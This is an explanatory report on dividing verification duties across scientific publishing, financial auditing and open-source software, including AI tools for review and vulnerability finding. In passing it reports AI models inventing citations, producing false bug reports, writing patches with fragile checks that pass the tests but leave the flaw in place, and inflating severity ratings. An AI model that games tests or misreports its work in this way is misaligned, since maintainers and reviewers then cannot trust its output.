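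Invented references are more common in papers by small teams and by less experienced researchers. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers know the literature less well and so find it harder to notice that a cited paper does not exist. The lower rate among larger teams is weak evidence against the idea that co-authors rely on one another to check, which might make larger teams do worse. The evidence is weak because larger teams may also have more experienced members.

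The study also found that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators, so they catch about 21%. If invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts throughout the period, those manuscripts contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the invented ones. Moderators therefore did better than chance at catching invented references even though they were not looking for them, probably because careless papers tend to have several faults.

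The researchers found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. The sample excludes rejected papers, so it would miss any that a journal turned down after a reviewer noticed a fake reference. Invented references were clearly rarer in the top tenth of journals by standing and more common in the bottom tenth, but standing otherwise made little difference.

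These catch rates are low, but hardly anyone had the job of checking. arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission suits the site and belongs in its category, and reviewers concentrate on methods, originality and correctness. NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but its statement mentions no consequence for missing them. Much like Georgia's trial judges, those reviewers had an instruction to verify rather than a duty. The catch rates therefore can't show how well moderators or reviewers would do if they had such a duty. That is easier to study by planting errors in manuscripts.

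### What authors and reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 citations, and they manually confirmed that 739 of these, in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

The count includes some real papers with badly wrong titles. One wrong title for a paper on AugMix, an image-recognition method, appeared in 16 papers, perhaps because the "cite" button on the reviewing site OpenReview supplied it. If so, the website, rather than any author, is the cheapest cost avoider, because one correction there would prevent the error in every later paper.

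The researchers also surveyed colleagues about their habits and received 94 valid responses. Of these, 91.5% said authors were primarily responsible for accurate citations, while 3.2% named reviewers and 2.1% publishers. But 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 13 of the 75 who used AI tools had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated how careful they were.

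Only 30 people answered as reviewers. Of these, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, the true share of reviewers who do not check thoroughly could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

Giving reviewers the duty would create much more work than giving it to authors. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. If each had forty references and three reviewers looked up all of them, the reviewers would make about 2.6 million searches, three times as many as the authors would need. Authors should also already have most of the papers they cite. A conference can run one automated scan instead, and 70.2% of the respondents strongly supported building such checks into submission systems. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, has hired GPTZero to look for fabricated citations during peer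 review. Sigurðsson cautions that these tools take a lot of work to test and deploy, and that they soon go out of date.

Some fake references are discovered by accident. Naddaf and Quill describe in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Researchers can easily spot a fake paper under their own name, but usually only after publication, and nobody receives a notification if the AI model invented the author too.

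### Giving authors a tool to check with

Looking up titles does not expose a flawed proof or a badly designed experiment, and few papers come with computer-checked proofs. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) searches for such errors and reports them to the authors before submission. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, offered it to authors in November 2025, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, followed in January 2026.

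*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) explains why running an AI model on a paper many times is a poor way to find errors. If each run raises ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten runs give the authors about 100 problems to check and find one critical error on average. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) instead divides the paper into segments, uses more computing power on the difficult ones and has separate AI agents examine each. Another agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch papers or theorems the agents made up.

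Google tested this on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions. A single run of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model found 16 of the errors (55.2%), while PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The test did not measure false alarms. It may also overstate how well PAT worked for authors at STOC and ICML, who tried versions that used older models.

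Jayaram and colleagues infer that arXiv would have caught more than half of these errors if it had run a single model once on each submission. The model would probably also have raised many false alarms. If it flagged ten possible problems per paper, arXiv would have about 400,000 to deal with each month, which is a good reason to send them to the authors, who know the work best.

Authors were keen to try the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), at least at STOC. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers by the end of the trial. At ICML, the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers, equivalent to 18% of the 24,371 submissions, although the organisers restricted access at first.

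In a survey after the STOC trial, 11.6% of respondents said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages. Jayaram and colleagues note that STOC reviewers rarely check proofs in full, so such errors would probably have gone unnoticed. At ICML, 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory reported an error of this kind, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of the feedback.

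Respondents may have been the authors PAT helped most. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 responses for some 4,500 papers. If PAT found no serious gaps in the theory papers of authors who did not respond, the true share of theory papers in which it found such gaps would be nearer 7% than 35%. The published results are also inconsistent. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the later paper reports 90.7% and fewer responses.

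PAT's feedback needs checking too. Only 55.8% of respondents at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues tell authors, the recipients of this feedback, that verifying it is their responsibility. An expert can usually dismiss a mistaken objection to a proof, but a less experienced author might spend days trying to fix a correct proof.

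Using PAT is voluntary and reviewers never see its feedback, so an author can ignore a serious warning without the conference finding out. The programme therefore makes checking easier without adding to the author's duty. Keeping the feedback private is still useful, because authors would be less willing to use PAT if its criticisms could count against them.

Jayaram and colleagues also warn that authors may fix the obvious faults and leave the deeper ones, which would make weak papers look stronger and reviewers' work harder. Some reviewers may not manage that harder work. The same paper cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules.

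NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered PAT to their authors as well. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues report in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 54.4% of respondents at NeurIPS noticed "an improvement in performance", but they don't explain what had improved. Neither Google nor the conferences have reported whether papers that went through PAT received better reviews, were more likely to be accepted or needed fewer corrections later. Comparing these papers with others would not show whether PAT helped, because authors who volunteer to use it may already be more careful. A conference could find out by offering PAT to authors chosen by lottery and comparing their papers with those of the authors who entered but were not chosen.

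## How does financial auditing divide the duty between a company and its auditor?

In financial auditing, the producer and the recipient of a company's accounts both have a duty to verify them. The company's managers must check and certify the accounts, and an independent auditor then tests them. The auditor may rely on the company's own checks only after testing those checks, whereas reviewers of a scientific paper rarely learn how carefully its authors checked it. Investors may rely on the auditor's opinion without repeating the work.

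The company produces the accounts, and the auditor receives them first. The auditor then produces an opinion, which investors receive. Most investors could not check the accounts themselves, because they cannot see the company's records. The auditor is also a gatekeeper, because American public companies have to publish audited accounts every year.

### What managers certify

The main American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, its procedures for preventing and finding errors, such as requiring one employee to approve payments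 that another has entered.

Under another section of the act, an officer who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The penalty applies only if the officer knew the report was false, but officers must also certify that they have recently evaluated the controls, so they cannot honestly sign without checking anything.

Section 404 adds an annual assessment. *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, requires managers to report each year on whether the controls work. The auditor must also give its own opinion on the controls, though smaller companies are exempt from this requirement. These assessments are expensive. Cunningham (2025), a specialist in corporate governance, testified that a House subcommittee was examining whether such rules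 discourage companies from going or staying public.

### Testing what the company supplies

Much of the information that auditors use comes from the company itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies, and its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires them to test either whether this information is accurate and complete or the company's controls over it. ISA 500, the equivalent standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires auditors to evaluate whether the information is reliable enough for their purposes.

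An auditor who wants to know whether customers will pay their bills might ask the company for a list of unpaid invoices, sorted by age. To test the list's accuracy, the auditor picks entries and finds the invoice behind each one. To test its completeness, the auditor picks unpaid invoices from the files and looks for them in the list. The first test alone would not reveal an invoice missing from the list, just as looking up every claim in an AI summary will not reveal what the summary left out.

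From the 2026 financial year, auditors must also do more to check electronic records that a company received from outsiders, such as bank statements. They must find out where the records came from and how the company handled them (PCAOB, 2025). They must then test whether the company changed the records, or test its controls over them. A company that uses an AI tool to copy figures from invoices could change the figures by accident.

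Under AS 1105, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works just by asking the company's staff. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's statement that it has verified its work is not enough evidence for the recipient. The auditor also has to consider whether a disclaimer makes a third party's evidence less reliable. The disclaimer may protect whoever wrote it, but it does not reduce the auditor's duty.

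The standard has stricter rules for specialists who work for the company, such as property valuers. The auditor has to test the company data these specialists used and evaluate their assumptions and methods, and needs more persuasive evidence if the company could influence the specialists' conclusions. These rules cover only people and firms, but an AI valuation seems to call for similar caution, because a company can rerun the AI with different instructions until it produces the value the company wants.

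### The audit risk model

How much an auditor has to test depends on how well the company's own checks work. The audit risk model expresses this as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

A material misstatement is an error in a company's accounts large enough to matter to investors. Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain one if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss such an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Audit risk is the chance that such an error gets past both and the auditor approves the accounts.

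Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%. If the company's controls fail half the time, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 5% ÷ (100% × 50%), or 10%. If the auditor cannot rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100% and the permitted detection risk falls to 5%, so the auditor's tests have to catch 95% of material errors instead of 90%.

This affects how many items the auditor has to check. If one in twenty invoices in a large account is wrong, a random sample of n invoices has a 0.95ⁿ chance of containing no wrong ones. The table shows the smallest sample that meets each target.

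| Errors the controls miss | Errors the auditor may miss | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 20% | 25% | 28 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 |

When controls fail half the time, relying on them lets the auditor check only 14 fewer invoices, so testing them may not be worth the effort. Good controls reduce the number much more. But the auditor cannot just take the company's word that its controls are good. Unless there is evidence that they work, the auditor must keep control risk at 100%. Even with that evidence, the auditor must do some direct testing of every significant account. By the same principle, other recipients may check less only after testing the producer's checks.

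The percentages look more precise than they are, because auditors often rate these risks as high, medium or low. Multiplying them is also valid only if the two checks fail independently, but a finance director who overrides the controls may also forge documents to deceive the auditor. If the controls miss half of all errors and the auditor misses 30% of the errors that remain, audit risk is 15%, three times the 5% target.

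### When a company uses AI in its accounts

Using AI does not relieve a company's officers of their duty to certify the accounts, or the auditor of its duty to test them. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, published a practice aid on the subject. *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the aid covers both companies' and auditors' use of AI.

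According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), auditors should find out early how much a company relies on AI, including in parts of the business that only indirectly affect the accounts. They should also distinguish AI from ordinary automation. A conventional program that calculates the tax on one invoice correctly will normally do the same for the next invoice of that kind, so a few correct results can be good evidence that it works. They are weaker evidence for a language model, which may handle two similar invoices differently.

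### When auditors use AI

American auditors have had little specific guidance on AI from their regulator, the PCAOB. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, the PCAOB's latest amendments cover using technology to analyse electronic data but do not deal specifically with AI. Audit firms assume that the existing standards allow them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then a board member, said firms needed clear guidance on validating AI models and documenting their use. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the current chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job.

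PCAOB inspectors already object when auditors keep poor records of what their AI tools did. CalCPA describes firms that used AI to look for unusual accounting entries but did not record how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they handled false alarms. This is a deficiency even if the tool was right. For audits of private companies, the records must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the AI did and why the team accepted the results. Noting that the team used an AI tool is not enough. A PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could take this too far and make using AI more expensive to defend than checking a sample by hand.

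Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) gives more detailed advice in *AI in audit* (2025), which describes two sets of records on an AI tool. The audit firm keeps a central account of what the tool does, when staff may use it and why the firm is confident that it works. The file for each audit records the tool's version, the data or prompts that the team entered and why the tool was suitable. A team that checks all of the tool's output against the cited sources may need to record less about the tool.

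The same guidance gives an example of how investigating a false alarm can reveal errors that a tool missed. An AI tool flags accounting entries because their values are unusual for their descriptions. The audit team investigates and finds that the values are correct, which suggests that something is wrong with the similar entries the tool did not flag. The team examines those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but have the wrong descriptions.

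In March 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and AI agents, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) applies much the same principle to software as the audit risk model applies to a company's controls. If a tool consistently does well in testing and the firm has trained its staff to use it, people may review its output less extensively. They may need to review more if auditors write their own prompts, because the firm cannot test those in advance. The guidance also warns that small errors can grow as one component of a system processes another's output, and recommends reviewing work at intermediate steps.

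A reviewer may need to do part of the task independently. For example, an auditor could list the risks themselves and compare their list with the AI's, which may reveal risks the AI left out. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that the firm and the responsible individuals remain accountable for the tools and the quality of the audit.

Audit firms may not know whether automated tools improve their audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British firms approve these tools. caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that none of the firms formally monitored the tools' effect on audit quality. Tests before a tool's release can show that it performs a task well, but not whether audit teams then find more errors or trust the tool too much.

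### How often auditors check too little

PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. Apart from wrong opinions, their most serious findings concern audits in which the firm approved the accounts or the controls without enough evidence. The table shows how often inspectors found such deficiencies at the six largest firms (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The first four firms, the Big Four, audit about 80% of the American stock market by value.

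| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

At BDO and Grant Thornton, one of the two most common problems in 2025 was inadequate testing of data or reports that the auditors relied on. So some auditors still use information without checking it properly, despite clear rules and inspections by a regulator. Inspectors also found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

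These percentages measure how often inspectors found that an auditor had not done enough to know whether a company's accounts were materially wrong. They are not escape rates, because a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were materially wrong, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also choose audits largely by risk, so the rates may be higher than for audits in general.

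Part of the Big Four's improvement may not be real. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have produced a combined rate of 14% to 17%, about double the published 8%. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and the post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request.

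The post puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, but this calculation can't show whether audits improved, inspections weakened, or the choice of audits to inspect changed. Its author admits that the explanation is speculative, because the law keeps draft reports confidential. Other countries do not show the same progress. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey in which the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022.

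### Who finds fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers, as described by the association's members who investigated them. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15%, managers' reviews 13% and external auditors 2%. Internal auditors work for the company and examine its records and controls, so they are part of the producer's own checks.

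External audits were in place at 83% of the organisations, so a lack of audits does not explain the 2%. But external auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and most of these frauds were much smaller. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, while 90% involved theft or misuse of assets, with a median loss of $100,000. The frauds that external auditors found first had a median loss of more than $330,000, more than twice the median for frauds exposed by tips.

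The 2% is therefore a poor measure of how well auditors do their job. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that people never attempted because they expected an audit, and the cases are not a random sample. Still, the figures suggest that neither the company's checks nor the auditor's can replace people who happen to know that something is wrong. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and many others came from customers and suppliers. Similarly, the errors in Deloitte's consulting report to the Australian government came to light when an outsider noticed an unlikely book title.

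### The company pays its auditor

An auditor works for investors but receives its fee from the company whose accounts it checks. An auditor that objects too often may lose the client. Investors cannot easily see how thorough an audit was, so a company that buys a cheap one may face no consequences. The problem is worse if the auditor also sells the company other services. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it.

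The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a committee of directors who are independent of the managers to hire the auditor and oversee its work. It also bars the auditor from keeping a client's books or designing its financial information systems, because the auditor would then be checking its own work. The partner in charge must change every five years, although the firm can stay. These rules weaken the managers' influence over the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor's fee.

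The ban on auditing one's own work also matters for AI, because an audit firm that built a client's AI accounting system would have a reason to overlook the system's mistakes. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AICPA was considering how technology and private equity investment in accounting firms should affect its independence rules.

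Inspections are the other safeguard. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least every three years, and publishes reports on the results. A firm therefore has a reason to check thoroughly even when its client would prefer it not to. This works only if the PCAOB is willing to publish unwelcome findings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post proposes that the committees that hire auditors ask them which findings were dropped between the draft and final inspection reports, and why, which the firms are legally free to disclose.

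## How do software projects divide the duty between contributors, maintainers and users?

Open-source projects let anyone read, use and change their code. They usually expect contributors to check a change before sending it, and the maintainers who run the project to check it again before accepting it. Users get the software free and without a guarantee, so a company that builds it into a product has to decide how much to check for itself. Unlike auditors, who charge for their checks, many maintainers work without pay. AI has greatly increased the amount of work people send them.

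### From a contributor to a company's product

A programmer who wants to fix a bug in an open-source program sends the maintainers a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the official code and include it in their next release. Many projects publish releases through a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A company's programmers can then install the new version with one command. They may also install it without noticing, because another package they use depends on it.

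| Party | Role | Usual checks | Consequence of not checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Producer of the change | Whether they may submit the code, and whether it works | Rejection, and less trust next time |
| Maintainer | Recipient of the change, producer of the release | Reading the change and running tests | Damage to the project's reputation |
| Package registry | Gatekeeper | Little beyond who controls the account | Few |
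| Company | Recipient of the release, producer of its own product | Known flaws in the parts it uses | Lost customers, lawsuits or fines |

A well-run project checks its code in many ways. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations. The slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) list human review, a large set of automated tests, programs that analyse the code for mistakes, AI review bots and fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd input to see if it crashes. Package registries such as npm and PyPI do much less checking. Anyone with an account can publish on them, usually without anyone there reading the code first.

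### What a sign-off certifies

People who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, end each change with the words "Signed-off-by" and their name. By adding this line, they certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The certificate covers only where the code came from, so a contributor can honestly sign a change that is full of bugs. By contrast, a lawyer who signs a brief under Rule 11 vouches for its content.

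The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a sign-off to a change, because only a person can legally certify the origin of code. It requires the person who submits the change to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

These rules grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers reached a consensus that a person must answer for every patch and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement therefore depends on individual maintainers, who can refuse a patch or stop trusting its sender.

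Contributors also have to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. The tag originally named the model, but a July patch, Brauner's *coding-assistants* (2026), shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" on the grounds that model names gave companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information. Maintainers can still use the shorter tag to identify changes that may need closer reading.

### Projects that accept AI help and projects that refuse it

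LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, also allows AI help, but it requires contributors to read and review everything an AI model wrote before they ask anyone else to look at it. Contributors should be confident that the change is "a good use of scarce maintainer time", and newcomers should start with small changes they fully understand. It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* reports that contributors must also name the tool they used.

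LLVM also expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review. Maintainers cannot see whether a contributor read the code, but they can easily test this by asking why a line is there.

The test is weaker if the contributor has a chatbot answer the question. In his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg complained that many people were sending curl long AI-written explanations instead of communicating as humans. He suspected that some of them did not understand the changes their agents had made. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Like arXiv's cap on submissions, the limit can be applied without proving who wrote what.

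Other projects have refused AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025. QEMU uses the same certificate of origin as the kernel, but its maintainers concluded that a contributor cannot confidently certify the right to submit AI output while the copyright status of that output is unsettled.

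A ban on AI-written code spares maintainers from reviewing it only if contributors obey the ban, and at curl a rule that relied on honesty soon stopped working. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, Stenberg added a form that required people reporting security flaws to declare any use of AI. They did so for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

### What automated tests let through

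Most projects run automated tests on every change, but *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that maintainers still need to review the changes that pass. METR, a research organisation, examined AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. It found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of them, even after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions.

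A project that relied on such tests alone would accept about one unsuitable change for every suitable one. Some of the unsuitable changes may have worked, since maintainers can also reject working code that is hard to maintain. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, has built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that this is the real test and that correct code is now the minimum. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each agent gets one difficult issue from a real project. Cognition then grades the change using tests that the agent could not see and criteria that maintainers wrote. The criteria cover whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the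 project's conventions.

Cognition released the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in its comparison. The benchmark uses hard issues, so maintainers would not necessarily reject half of the model's everyday changes.

A security fix can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying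 cause in place.

The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, chose complex flaws, and newer models may do better. But their result is a reason for a maintainer who knows the code to read a security fix even if it passes all the tests.

METR and Cognition both treat the maintainer's judgement as correct, so their numbers cannot measure how many defects maintainers miss. AI scans of code that people reviewed long ago provide some evidence. In November 2026, one scan of curl, which Stenberg calls one of the most widely scrutinised code bases in the world, found 41 genuine problems that review, tests and fuzzing had all missed. This does not give a catch rate for human review, because nobody knows how many problems the code contained in total.

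### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl used to pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports that were simply false. Stenberg's slides include one in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash did not happen. A sender could produce such a report in minutes, with a chance of a reward and no penalty for being wrong, while curl's volunteers had to work out that it was nonsense.

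Stenberg tried banning senders who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough. On 1 February 2026 curl closed the bounty.

In March the project returned to HackerOne, its former reporting platform, and found that false reports had largely stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024, and that many of the others described ordinary bugs. Ending the reward probably discouraged some careless senders. Better AI models must also have played a part, because maintainers of more than twenty other projects told him they had seen the same change.

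The better reports increased the maintainers' workload. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a May 2026 post that puts the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For a stretch in October, about ten arrived each day. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work, and good reports take longer. A maintainer needs only one search to find that a reported function doesn't exist, but has to work out what the code does to check a plausible flaw.

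In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg rejects the common advice to ignore AI-written reports. He argues that most of them are accurate, and that leaving a real flaw in place because an AI model found it would betray curl's users. He notes that no law obliges an open-source project to fix anything, but curl has a reputation to protect, and some of its developers sell support to customers who expect secure releases. The project also cannot simply refuse to list minor flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE), because that programme has an appeals process and someone else would then list them.

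Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in public, as Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. The new policy lets outsiders share the work of handling each report, though it does not reduce that work. It also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before a fix is available, so curl still handles serious flaws in private.

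AI has also brought curl more help. By 21 November 2026, the project had merged code from over 200 people that year, a record. In his *Daniel's week* email of that date, Stenberg credited AI tools with helping many of them. As a result, he was spending more time reviewing their changes. curl's maintainers still approve every contribution themselves.

### Thousands of reports and few fixes

Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from May.

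| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, patched as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Some delay is normal, since most of these reports are less than six months old and maintainers need time to write and release a fix.

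A more widely reported count of fixed flaws is lower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The sum, 5,083, is almost exactly the dashboard's total, so the two counts differ mainly in how many flaws are listed as fixed. This may be because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period, so fixes appear there late.

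VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes from the ledger that maintainers fixed only 15 flaws between early September and November. The dashboard's count of fixed flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard, finds that only part of the criticism holds up. But even on the dashboard's figures, maintainers have fixed only one in eight of the flaws.

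Most of Anthropic's reports describe real bugs. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check its findings, and they confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures whether a bug exists, but a maintainer also has to decide whether it matters.

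curl's maintainers have published their verdicts on a batch of 45 reports, so it is possible to compare the two measures. They had joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends projects reports straight from its models, after Anthropic found a serious flaw in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
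- 3 were not bugs at all
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about

91% of the reports identified a real problem, close to the outside firms' rate, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, though curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in severity ratings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

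Maintainers are best placed to make this judgement because they know how people use their software, but making it takes time even when the report is right. If each of the 45 reports took three hours, curl's maintainers spent 135 hours on them, or 27 hours per vulnerability. They also got 36 ordinary bugs to fix, which probably no user had noticed. Most of the patches that came with the reports needed more human work.

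Anthropic is also short of people to check reports. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. By November the outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the 37,966 possible flaws, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without that review, some at the projects' request. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* warns that the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

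This shift of work is fairer because projects consent to it and can leave. Stenberg has said he may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial. In early December curl received another 25, all of low severity, and he wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 5 December 2026 that the team had put them off until after its next release. Anthropic could spare maintainers some of the work by having its models apply each project's published severity guidelines before sending a report, which would be a small burden compared with hours of a maintainer's time.

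### Build records and lists of components

A company that installs a package often receives a finished file instead of the code the maintainers reviewed, and someone may have altered the software in between. In 2024 an attacker who had spent years becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, added a backdoor to it. The instructions that activated the backdoor were only in the release files, so nobody could find them by reading the public code.

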